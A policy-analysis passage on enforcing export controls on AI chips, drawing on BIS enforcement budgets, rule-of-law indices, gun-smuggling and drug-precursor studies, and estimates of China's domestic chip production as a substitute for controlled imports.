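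Detection in the transit country also has to lead to a real penalty. Suppose the United States imposes a penalty of four times the value of the goods, but the transit country only confiscates the profit and adds a 10% fine. At the lower margin, the smuggler can expect to make about 3% of the value of each shipment. He would make 6.6% without any controls in the transit country, so its controls cut his expected profit by about half. If its courts imposed the American penalty instead, he would lose money.

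A country that hosts only part of the route can matter more to the result than the country that wrote the rule, but it has less reason to spend money on enforcement.

### The resources of the US enforcer

BIS, the main enforcer of the American rules, is small for the job. At the February 2026 hearing, Peters said it had collected roughly $278 million in penalties and other recoveries in fiscal 2025, which Mangalorean's report compared with funding of about $191 million. According to Peters's written testimony, the enforcement arm had $87 million and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution.

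The $191 million appears to be the budget of the whole bureau, including the staff who process licences. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that a proposed $303 million would be $112 million more than the fiscal 2025 level, which gives the same figure. Enforcement therefore brought in about 3.2 times its own cost, or about 1.5 times the cost of the entire bureau. (Kessler's $324 million in penalties for 2025 is higher than either figure from Peters. He may have been using the calendar year, and neither official reconciled the numbers.)

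The enforcement arm has since grown. Kessler put its fiscal 2026 budget at $122 million and requested $301 million for 2027 to expand it from 299 posts to 669. BIS as a whole requested $450 million and 1,077 posts for 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, up from a 2026 budget that Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* gives as $235 million. The House Appropriations Committee also backed an increase, according to its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*, but a committee bill does not itself appropriate money.

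The number of officials abroad is less clear. In June 2025 Kessler said BIS had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). At the February hearing, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said only 11 were carrying out end-use checks. In July Kessler spoke of 25 "enforcement officials stationed overseas", with 65 planned. The figure of 25 may include other jobs or unfilled posts, or BIS may have sent more people abroad in the meantime.

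Even if 11 officers each made two checks a week for 50 weeks, they would complete only 1,100 a year. Those checks would have to cover all controlled goods worldwide, including machine tools and aircraft parts as well as chips. A few dozen more officers would help a good deal, but the United States would still depend on foreign officials for most of what it knows about a shipment after it arrives.

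Enforcement capacity depends on how an agency fills and allocates its posts, as well as on its budget. The US Government Accountability Office found that 9% of funded posts at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, and that the bureau had no long-term plan for the staff it needed. BIS had last assessed its bureau-wide workload in 2016, before the chip export controls and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. More than half of the 182 posts it added between 2013 and 2024 went to a new office that deals with foreign threats in American technology supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. The enforcement arm gained 76 posts, and the unit that reviews licences gained one, for a total of 218.

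Officials who ask for money have a reason to say they are overstretched. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement arm should be "orders of magnitude larger", but his request would only increase its staff by a factor of 2.2. GAO's own budget was not at stake, and its findings support the more modest claim that the work has grown faster than the staff.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further in April 2026, arguing that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The 2025 figures make this plausible, but they give the average return on existing staff, and the next agent may bring in less. Revenue is also a poor measure of deterrence, because BIS would collect nothing if everyone obeyed the rules. An agency that needed the fines would tend to pursue established companies, which can pay and sometimes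 report their own violations, and neglect front companies that may be moving more of the chips. Kessler said that BIS agents had helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. Stopping such a scheme early could be worth far more to the United States than any fine, but would hardly show up in the penalty figures.

### Comparing countries

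Researchers who compare countries often start with general indices of how well a state works. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine surveys and expert ratings into scores for government effectiveness, the rule of law and other qualities. The World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index includes a score for how effectively a country investigates crimes. These indices cover most of the world and appear regularly, but they describe the state as a whole. A country may collect taxes efficiently while none of its customs officers can recognise an AI server. The scores also tend to rise with income, so they are little help in choosing between two rich trading hubs.

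The Peddling Peril Index comes closer to measuring what export controls require. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security use it to rank 200 countries and territories. The 2023/2024 edition has 104 indicators and relies mostly on data from 2022 and 2023. Most indicators add points, but others subtract them, for example if a country was involved in violating sanctions on North Korea. Experts can also adjust the score in two places.

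The team sorts the indicators into five categories and scales each to a fixed maximum: 100 points for international commitments, 200 for legislation, 200 for the ability to monitor and detect trade, 400 for the ability to stop the financing of weapons programmes, and 400 for enforcement. The financing score draws heavily on international money-laundering ratings. The average country scored 579 out of a possible 1,300. France came first with 1,083 and North Korea last with −188.

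| Country | Rank | Total (1,300) | Legislation (200) | Monitoring (200) | Enforcement (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 1,075 | 198 | 157 | 360 |
| Singapore | 5 | 1,041 | 192 | 166 | 348 |
| United Arab Emirates | 36 | 898 | 200 | 166 | 312 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 881 | 198 | 145 | 305 |
| Thailand | 55 | 776 | 180 | 153 | 233 |
| Indonesia | 90 | 600 | 93 | 135 | 166 |
| China | 94 | 578 | 197 | 162 | 58 |
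| Russia | 123 | 464 | 188 | 155 | −105 |

On these figures, Singapore, the Emirates and Malaysia all score well above average on enforcement, and Singapore is close to the United States. If chips leak through them, a general lack of capacity is probably not the whole explanation. The amount of trade matters too, because smugglers find more cover and more forwarding companies in a busy port than in a quiet one, even if the quiet port has much worse inspectors. Albright and colleagues note that since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, smugglers have exploited countries with well-developed systems as well as those with poor ones.

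Indonesia's monitoring score is not far below Malaysia's, but its legislation score is less than half of Malaysia's, so officers who find a suspicious crate may have no legal ground to hold it.

The scores need care because the indicators mainly concern nuclear goods and were not designed for chips. Malaysia had 198 of the 200 points for legislation before it controlled AI chips. Its trade ministry introduced those controls in July 2025 through a directive under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2025). The high score reflected a general law that Malaysia could extend quickly, but not the ministry's lack of information about who was importing the chips. The score is also a poor measure of how well a country could police rented computing power.

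Many indicators measure activity that outsiders can see. A country earns enforcement points for signing assistance agreements, having its own sanctions list and taking part in foreign training. The team writes that more training does not necessarily mean more effective enforcement, yet it increased the weight of the training indicator in this edition. A government that wanted to look competent could earn a fair number of these points without offending anyone.

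The team relied on public data and did not visit the countries or send them questionnaires. It interviewed experts with knowledge of more than 60 countries and checked what governments had reported to the United Nations about their laws. It had to leave out factors such as what a government knows about supply chains on its territory and how well its intelligence services detect smuggling networks. These may be the most useful things to know for chips.

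Adding up the points can also hide a fatal weakness in one category behind a strength in another. Russia ranks just above Colombia, with 464 points to 462, although Colombia scored 115 for enforcement and Russia −105. Russia's laws and customs systems make up the difference, but they do not stop a shipment that the government wants. The category scores are more useful than the rank for judging a particular route, but they can mislead too. Hong Kong, a major trading hub with its own customs service, has the same scores as mainland China in all five categories, and the index marks it as difficult to rank.

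No index measures the chance that a particular violation ends in punishment, a probability used in the deterrence formula. It cannot be calculated from convictions alone, because nobody knows how many violations went unnoticed. Inspectors could estimate it better by choosing some end-use checks at random. Checks that follow a tip are better for catching violators, but they are a poor measure of how common violations are. If inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen buyers and found chips missing at eight, they could estimate the overall rate of diversion and compare it with the number of cases that ended in a penalty. They could sample only buyers they know about, so a country would first need a record of who had imported the chips.

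## Border control and leakage from neighbouring countries

Border control is the ability to keep a controlled item in or out of a territory. It depends partly on enforcement capacity, such as trained customs officers, and partly on things no agency can change, such as the length of the coast or the laws of neighbouring countries. Smugglers can choose their route, so seizing more goods at one port may divert the next shipment to another.

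Border control is easier with few entry points, because a government can put its best staff and scanners at all of them. But the staff still have to find smuggled goods among everything else passing through. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013), in *Cross-Border Spillover*, count 18 main ports of entry along the whole US-Mexico border. Smugglers drive guns through such ports one to three at a time, hidden by heavy legal traffic.

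Bulky or detectable goods are easier to stop at a border. A turbine is too large to hide in luggage, and radioactive material sets off detectors at many ports. A gun shows up on an X-ray, but a smuggler can take it apart and send the pieces separately.

Low value per kilogram also makes leakage easier to prevent, because a smuggler has to cover the cost of drivers, bribes and lost shipments. Cement sells for about ten cents a kilogram, a one-kilogram handgun for several hundred dollars, and a kilogram of cocaine for tens of thousands. AI chips, some of which reach China through Malaysia and Singapore, are closer to cocaine than to cement in value per kilogram. The smuggler earns the difference in price between the two sides of the border. Dube and colleagues cite a newspaper report that a $125 handgun from San Diego sold for three times as much just across the border in Tijuana, and for $500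 or more further south.

Border control matters much less if neighbouring countries have similar rules. For example, if guns are just as hard to buy across the border, smugglers have little reason to bring them in, and even an unguarded border may do little harm.

### Australia as an island

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's federal and state governments then agreed on broad gun reforms and carried them out over the next twelve months (Reuter and Mouzos 2003). They banned some firearms, mainly semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, bought them back from their owners, and introduced new rules on licensing, registration, storage and training. Owners handed in about 650,000 guns. Leigh and Neill, in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (2010), estimate that this cut the number of guns in the country by around a fifth.

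People who doubt that the reform would work elsewhere often point out that Australia is an island. Duenow and Connelly (2023), in *The effect of gun buy-back law reform on homicides and suicides*, write that its "hard border" makes trade in restricted firearms difficult, and suggest that buybacks may also work in other countries with non-porous borders. Researchers quoted by Snopes, a fact-checking site, gave a similar warning about applying the results to countries with land borders. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

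1. The reform reduced gun deaths.
2. It did so by making guns harder to get for people who would have misused them.
3. If smuggling had been easy, smuggled guns would have replaced many of those the government removed.
4. Smuggling was hard because the sea surrounds Australia.

Researchers have argued about the first premise for two decades, mainly because gun deaths were already falling before 1996. Leigh and Neill compared states by how many guns their residents gave up, and found that the buyback cut firearm suicide rates by almost 80%, with no significant effect on other deaths. Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, projected the earlier trends forward and compared them with what happened. They were sceptical of the reform in general, but found a significant effect on one outcome, firearm suicide. But *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide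 and Homicide* (2018) reports no additional fall in firearm suicides after accounting for earlier trends.

The evidence on homicide is weaker. In *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths*, Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi looked for sudden breaks in the data without assuming when they would occur, and concluded that the reform had no large effect on gun homicides or suicides. Macquarie University's *Australia 20 years after gun reform* (2016) describes a study in which total gun deaths fell by 3% a year before the reform and 5% a year after it. Gun homicides also fell faster after the reform, but the change was not statistically significant.

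Duenow and Connelly did find an effect on homicide. They compared Australia after 1996 with a "synthetic Australia", a weighted average of other rich countries whose combined gun homicide rate had matched Australia's until then. The real Australia had 0.135 fewer gun homicides per 100,000 people, which they convert to about 35 deaths a year at a population of 25.7 million. They estimate 77 fewer gun suicides a year by the same method, though they found some evidence that people switched to other means. When they repeated the comparison for 29 other countries without the reform, none diverged as much from its synthetic version, relative to how closely the two had matched before.

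The disagreement is partly due to the small number of deaths. Australia's gun homicide rate in 1995 was about 0.47 per 100,000, or about 85 deaths in a population of 18 million. Preventing 25 deaths a year would be well worthwhile, but an effect of that size is hard to distinguish from the existing downward trend.

Mass shootings are rarer still, but the change was more striking. *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* (Simon Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports 13 in the 18 years before the reform and none in the ten and a half years after it. If they had continued at the old rate, independently of one another, the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 2,000. Even NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of America's National Rifle Association, quotes a writer who accepts that mass shootings in Australia dropped significantly. But a man shot six members of his family at Osmington in 2018,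 and two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025. One of the Bondi attackers reportedly had a licence for his guns, so tighter border control would not have stopped him getting them.

Ramchand and Saunders reviewed these studies in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia* and judged the evidence strongest for reductions in firearm suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. This counts against the island argument, because a person in a suicidal crisis usually uses a gun that is already in the house and is unlikely to look for a smuggler. Smuggling matters most for professional criminals, who have the contacts and the money, and it is much less clear that the reform reduced killings by them.

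These studies also cannot show that the sea made a difference, because it surrounded Australia both before and after the 1996 reform. They can test the effect of the reform, but testing the effect of the border would require comparing places with similar laws and different borders.

Jamaica, an island of under three million people, has required gun licences for decades, and in 1974 it set up a special Gun Court with severe mandatory sentences. Yet it had more than 1,000 murders every year from 2004 to 2024, most of them committed with guns. Trinidad and Tobago, with about half as many people, had more than 600 murders in 2024. Both countries have gangs with money to spend on guns. Jamaica is within easy shipping distance of Florida, where guns are cheap and legal, and Trinidad is about 11 kilometres from Venezuela.

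Countries with land borders can have low gun homicide rates. Germany borders nine countries and Poland seven, and both usually have fewer than one gun homicide a year per 500,000 people. The synthetic Australia was almost entirely a weighted average of Spain (81.5%) and Chile (18.4%), which also have land borders. For that average to match Australia's gun homicide rate, at least one of the two must have had a rate about as low as Australia's or lower.

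So the sea is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low rate of gun homicide. It may still help, since these countries differ in many other ways, including wealth, policing and the number of gangs. Mahnken (2015), in *Forget Australia's Gun Laws*, suggested that American reformers study the island state of Hawaii. Hawaii has the same constitution and federal laws as other American states, which removes some of those differences. But it also has strict state laws and is far from the mainland, so it is hard to tell which of the two is responsible for its low rate of gun deaths.

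Australia's border is also porous. Its northernmost islands lie about four kilometres from Papua New Guinea, and a treaty lets local people cross without passports. NRA-ILA's *Report on Unprecedented Criminal Firearm Misuse in Melbourne* (2016) quotes the Melbourne newspaper The Age as saying that the smuggling of military-style firearms was a growing problem despite strict border controls. Criminals also got guns through theft or illegal sale inside the country. NRA-ILA is a campaign group with an interest in showing that gun laws fail, but the reporting it quotes is still evidence that being surrounded by sea doesn't prevent smuggling.

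The researchers Snopes quotes cited both Australia's geography and its effective police and customs services. Without those services, it would be fairly easy to smuggle guns into an island with large container ports. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Australia isn't a model for US gun control* gives other reasons for doubting that the reform would work in the United States, including the constitutional right to bear arms and an estimated 300 million guns already there. That many guns could keep criminals supplied for a long time without any smuggling.

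### What happens when the law next door changes

Dube and colleagues studied a case in which one country's gun laws changed and its neighbour's did not. Mexico has strict gun laws and a single authorised gun shop, run by the defence ministry. The four American states on its border had 7,240 licensed outlets in 2010. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. When the ban expired in September 2004, their sale became legal again in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico, while California kept its own ban.

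The expiry date had been fixed a decade earlier, so it could not have been a response to violence in Mexico. If American guns caused killings there, homicides should have risen more near the other three states than near California. The team tested this in 106 Mexican municipalities within 100 miles of a border port, using annual homicide counts from 2002 to 2006. In simplified form, their main equation is

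ln E(yⱼₜ) = αⱼ + βₜ + θ(proximityⱼ × postₜ) + controls + ln(populationⱼₜ)

Here yⱼₜ is the number of homicides in municipality j in year t. αⱼ absorbs permanent differences between municipalities, and βₜ absorbs changes common to all of them in a given year. Proximity is closeness to a port outside California, and post equals 1 after 2004. The coefficient θ measures how much more homicides rose in places closer to the states where the ban had ended. The controls include income, drug seizures, migration, and closeness to the border in general.

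Homicides rose 60% more at those ports than 100 miles away. The team estimates that the change caused at least 238 additional deaths a year in the area, or about 21% of all homicides there. Almost all the increase came from killings with guns, and it began within three months of the ban's expiry. The Mexican army also seized more rifles near these ports, but not significantly more handguns, as one would expect if assault weapons were responsible.

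The 60% figure is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from roughly 12% to 128%. Only three of the 38 municipalities directly on the border adjoin California, so a change in the drug trade specific to that area could distort a simple comparison between the California stretch and the rest of the border. Using distance reduces this problem, and the result held when the team dropped the municipalities closest to each of the other states in turn.

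It is harder to explain why homicides in Mexico did not fall measurably when the American ban began in 1994. Dube and colleagues attribute this to Mexican politics. For decades, drug cartels had paid officials of the ruling party for protection, which limited fighting between them. Competitive elections later broke up these arrangements, and extra guns were more dangerous when the cartels were fighting over territory. Consistent with this explanation, homicides rose more after 2004 in places where local elections had already become more competitive, especially where there was much drug trafficking. A simpler reason may also be that the 1994 ban let Americans keep and resell the assault weapons they already owned, so the supply would have shrunk slowly.

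Guns can cross US state lines without a customs check. Knight (2013), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, used 2009 federal records tracing guns recovered by police to the states that supplied them. Guns tended to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, which suggests that gun laws affect trafficking. The flows were larger between nearby states.

The largest flow of guns was from Indiana to Illinois, where police recovered more than 1,000 guns from Indiana in 2009, according to Brown University (2011), Knight's employer. Chicago borders Indiana, which has weaker gun laws. Crimes were also more likely to involve a gun in states near others with weak gun laws. This is a correlation, and states with different gun laws may differ in other ways that affect crime. The tracing records cover only guns that police recovered and chose to trace, which may not be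 typical of all trafficked guns.

Both studies show that leakage occurs but that distance limits it. If guns moved freely, those from Arizona would soon have reached Mexican towns next to California in the same numbers as towns next to Arizona, and Dube and colleagues would have found no difference between the two. Carrying a gun further costs more and increases the risk of arrest, and a Mexican trafficker may also have to cross a rival cartel's territory. A strict law can therefore keep some of its effect even when a neighbour across a land border has a lax one.

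### When one country can undo the work of the others

*From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, distinguishes three ways in which separate efforts can combine. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies similar distinctions to cooperation between states.

With a total-effort good, the contributions add up. For example, cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions has the same effect on the climate whichever country does it. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the result. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each family builds the sea wall along its own land, so the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Eradicating smallpox was similar, since no country could safely stop vaccinating until the last natural outbreak ended, in Somalia in 1977. With a best-effort good, a single success is enough, as when one country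 deflects an asteroid and the rest of the world is safe without doing anything.

Stopping smuggled goods can be a total-effort or a weakest-link problem, depending on how easily smugglers can switch routes. Suppose smugglers try to send 1,000 guns to a region through five countries, 200 through each. If every country stops 90%, 100 guns get through. If one country then stops checking, 280 get through when the smugglers keep to their original routes, but all 1,000 get through when they can send everything through the unchecked country.

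| Situation | Guns that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|
| All five countries stop 90% | 100 |
| One stops none, and no traffic moves | 280 |
| One stops none, and half of the other traffic moves there | 640 |
| One stops none, and all of the traffic moves there | 1,000 |

The four careful countries stop 720 guns if smugglers cannot change their route. This is the total-effort case, in which each country's checks help regardless of what the others do. But if smugglers can change route at no cost, the careful countries stop none, even if they raise their detection rate from 90% to 99%. If the fifth country then stopped half the guns passing through it, the total getting through would fall to 500. The real gun trade is somewhere in between, since moving guns over long distances is costly.

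The table also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. A smuggler who pays $125 for a gun and can sell it for $500 will lose an average of $75 per gun if officers seize nine out of ten (0.1 × 500 − 125). Most smugglers would then give up. If one country stops checking, they can profit again as long as the detour costs less than $375 per gun. A gap in the controls can therefore create new traffic as well as divert existing traffic.

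Some parts of border control are closer to a best-effort good. If one police force identifies the members of a smuggling network and shares their names, every country on the route can use that information.

Hirshleifer argued that countries have less reason to leave the work to others when everyone's protection depends on the country that does the least, because a country that does less also reduces its own protection. This argument holds only if every country wants the protection, and a transit country may have little use for it.

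Whether leakage defeats a regime also depends on how much harm a small leak can do. A gun law that halves the supply to criminals may prevent many deaths even though thousands of guns still get through. A regime that protects samples of a deadly virus can fail completely if one vial escapes, and a regime that protects files can fail the same way if one copy crosses a border undetected.

### Cooperation as a substitute for a barrier

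Australia relied on cooperation between its states, because people can carry guns overland from one to another. John Howard, the prime minister in 1996, later explained in an account published by the BMJ that the national government controlled gun imports but not ownership, sale or use, so he had to persuade the states to pass uniform laws. A state that refused could have become a source of guns for the others, as Indiana is for Chicago. Reuter and Mouzos emphasise that all the governments quickly made consistent changes, which would have been much harder without the shock of Port Arthur.

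Since 1991, members of the European Union have shared minimum standards for civilian guns, and many have stopped routine checks at the borders between them. Broadly similar laws were not enough, because traffickers needed only one type of weapon that one country treated more leniently. One of the gunmen in the Paris attacks of January 2015 used weapons that a shop in Slovakia had lawfully sold as blank-firing guns, which someone had converted back to fire live ammunition. The EU adopted common standards for deactivating firearms later that year, and tightened the rules on blank-firing conversions in 2017.

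Because distance limits the gun trade, a government may be able to stop most of the flow by cooperating with a few nearby supplier countries. For lighter and more valuable goods, it would have to cooperate with more distant countries too. If one neighbour refuses to cooperate, the others can inspect everything that arrives from it, but this slows legal trade and brings back the border checks that cooperation was supposed to replace.

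Cooperation also lasts only as long as the neighbour's government wants it to. Mexico had no say when the United States let its assault weapons ban expire in 2004. It later sued American gun manufacturers for allegedly helping to supply the cartels, but in June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that an American law protecting the industry barred the suit. Mexico can search more cars entering from the United States, but American legislators still decide how easily traffickers can buy guns there.

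## Control of a key input

A government that cannot watch every border may still control something that every violator needs. If 10,000 workshops use a dangerous chemical and an agency can make 1,000 inspections a year, it can visit each workshop only once a decade. But if only five factories make the chemical, the agency can visit each factory 200 times a year, or post an officer in each and spend the rest of its budget elsewhere. The factories are also easier to punish because they cannot close and reopen under another name, as a workshop can.

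For this to work, the chemical has to be a key input, meaning something that an activity cannot do without, has few suppliers and is hard to replace. In more detail, the conditions are:

1. Users need the input, so less of it means less of the activity.
2. Few producers make it, and the governments imposing the control can reach them.
3. Substitutes appear slowly. A substitute may be the same input from a new producer, a different input that does the same job, or the finished product from somewhere else.
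4. Officials can detect the input, count it and withhold it from particular users.

Drug makers need water, but nobody could withhold it from them alone. The chemicals that damage the ozone layer were much easier to control because a limited number of companies made them.

A successful control raises the input's price, which makes finding a substitute more profitable, so most such controls weaken over time. A control's effect also depends on whether the input gets used up. A drug maker who has emptied a barrel needs another, but a computer chip keeps working for years, so cutting off new chips leaves the old ones in place. The old chips do lose much of their value relative to newer ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022. About 25,000 of the B200 chips that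 Nvidia was shipping in 2025 would match their computing power.

### Methamphetamine precursors

Illegal laboratories make methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Such chemicals are called precursors because they become part of the finished drug. In the mid-1990s a few distributors handled much of the supply that reached American laboratories, and in 1995 the federal government took action against them.

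After officials shut down suppliers of the chemicals, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%, according to *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009). Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and drug treatment admissions by 35%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. Although few suppliers sold the chemicals that the laboratories needed, producers eventually found other sources. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even during the shortage.

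The result is harder to interpret because a new federal rule in August 1995 also extended controls to products containing only ephedrine. Other researchers have credited that rule with a fall of 48% to 71% in hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada, and they were probably measuring part of the same fall.

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of them effective. Both times authorities closed a company, the intervention worked, as did five of the ten rules on wholesalers, but only seven of the 25 rules on retail sales did. This fits the idea that a few suppliers are easier to supervise than many shops. However, the numbers are small, and the review counted some retail rules as effective only because police found fewer laboratories.

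After many American states restricted retail sales in 2004 and 2005, police seized 36% fewer laboratories, but the drug's price and consumption did not change because Mexican producers filled the gap. A 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, which the review summarises, estimated that precursor controls raised American producers' costs by 114% to 190%, but that imports offset 62% to 83% of the effect on the price.

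By then much of the methamphetamine supply depended on pseudoephedrine in Mexico, where American officials could not withhold it. In 2007 the Mexican authorities closed a company suspected of importing it illegally. Treatment admissions in Mexico fell by 56%, and the share of Americans who reported using methamphetamine in the past month fell by 45%.

The longest-lasting effect followed a 2006 US rule controlling sodium permanganate, a substitute for potassium permanganate in cocaine processing. The United States had controlled potassium permanganate since 1989, and the resulting cocaine shortage lasted a year or two. American production and exports of sodium permanganate surged in the early 2000s. After the 2006 rule, cocaine seizures fell by 22% and past-year use by 32%, with little or no recovery in the five to eight years for which researchers had data.

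That result may overstate the rule's effect. Much of the evidence on precursors comes from one team, led by James Cunningham. In *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, Giommoni (2024) criticised the team's studies for disregarding other explanations of sudden changes in drug markets. For example, the Mexican government also began a military campaign against the cartels in December 2006, which may have disrupted the cocaine trade.

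A country may be unable to control an input if its neighbours don't control it too. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules on pharmacy sales of methamphetamine precursors in 2009, organised groups began to bring the chemicals in from neighbouring countries with looser rules. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no clear effect on arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but more involvement of organised crime.

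### The case for governing AI through hardware

Sastry and colleagues were the first to argue in full that AI chips meet these conditions, although others had pointed to the importance of hardware before 2024. They first argue that the chips are necessary. From about 2010, the computing power used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, while the amount that a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more, and they would probably not have done so unless the extra computing power improved their models.

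Experiments pointed the same way. Researchers found that a model's error falls smoothly as compute grows, approximately as

L = aC^(−b)

where L is the error in predicting the next word, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants. An influential estimate from 2020 put b at about 0.05, which means that ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11%. Returns this small make the input matter more, since a developer who wants a much better model by this route needs many times more compute.

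They also rely on chips being easy to find, count and withhold. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling and networking. Someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, but neither problem is as bad as trying to locate a file. Their ratings for the other ingredients of AI are much lower:

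| | Detectable | Excludable | Countable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Trained models also get a high rating for concentration because few companies produce leading ones. But a copy of the weights can run on perhaps a few dozen chips, and officials would struggle to find it. Published algorithms are no easier to recall. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failure to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. They conclude that rules on how people use finished models cannot prevent the worst harms alone, and that governments also need to supervise training, which takes far more hardware.

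The ratings are judgements, and some average over very different cases. The "medium" rating for the excludability of trained models, for example, covers both models kept on guarded servers and open-weight models. The high rating for the concentration of compute matters most for this argument and is also the most likely to change.

Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026), argues that nuclear arms control offers AI a good model for rules but a poor one for enforcement, because data, algorithms, compute and talent are "all distributed across the global economy". That is true of data, algorithms and talent, but a handful of firms still make the leading chips. Amir's better evidence is that SMIC, China's leading foundry, was soon producing advanced processors for a Huawei phone despite the controls. This shows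 that China could make such chips, but not how many it could make or at what cost.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

Compute estimates often use H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), compared with about 20 million worldwide. Chinese-designed chips supply about 904,000 of China's total (560,000 to 1.1 million), including about 700,000 from Huawei's Ascend line. Imported chips, both lawful and smuggled, supply a similar amount, and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad supply the rest.

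About half of the AI computing power inside China comes from chips of Chinese design, but Huawei did not make all the parts of those chips in China. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the company violated export controls to obtain from TSMC more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. ChinaTalk counts roughly 600,000 Ascend 910B chips, which have one die each, and 650,000 of the 910C, which have two, for a total of about 1.9 million dies. SMIC made some of these, but the TSMC stock could in principle have supplied them all, leaving aside losses in assembly.

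The memory also came from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips. Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. The 904,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to what China could produce after the stacks ran out.

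Patel and colleagues expected memory to be the bottleneck. They forecast that CXMT, China's main producer of ordinary computer memory, would make about two million high-bandwidth memory stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They thought Huawei could make more than five million if memory were unlimited.

Later reports partly support the forecast. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, which draws on results published at the end of October, reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce high-bandwidth memory in volume, although CXMT has become the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory. CXMT has reportedly begun trial production of a recent high-bandwidth type. Huawei ships chips with high-bandwidth memory of its own design but does not disclose who makes the memory. If that supplier is Chinese and can expand production,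 the forecast was too low.

Huawei's published specifications suggest rapid improvement from a low base. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the memory in its two Ascend 950 models moves 1.6 and 4 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300. Huawei plans to reach 9.6 with a chip due in early 2027. But memory speed is only one part of a chip's performance. Huawei's announced memory architecture also requires very precise bonding of silicon wafers, which could raise costs and the number of defective units.

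Sales figures can be misleading here. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reported that in autumn 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, had already described Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, as set to dominate China's AI server market. Huawei published no figures with Xu's claim, and Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has independently verified it. The claim may well be true, but Nvidia was selling very little in China by then, and a company can lead a market that is short of chips. Xu also said that Huawei's chips were weaker than imported ones and that it could not make enough of them to meet domestic demand.

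The manufacturing gap is the main reason. China still cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported that less than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's at the same level of technology. They expected China to stay at least one generation behind in hardware unless the controls eroded or China solved several hard problems at once. Production numbers are uncertain, though. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cited a report of 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascend chips of all types.

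China's substitute, then, is inferior and in short supply. Four years after the October 2022 controls, China had not replaced what it could no longer buy, whereas methamphetamine producers had largely recovered in eighteen months. Drug laboratories only had to find another seller of a common chemical, while Chinese foundries have to do without machines that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The controls have also lasted despite large leaks, some of which came from the way governments introduced them, such as the choice to give Samsung's customers a month to stockpile.

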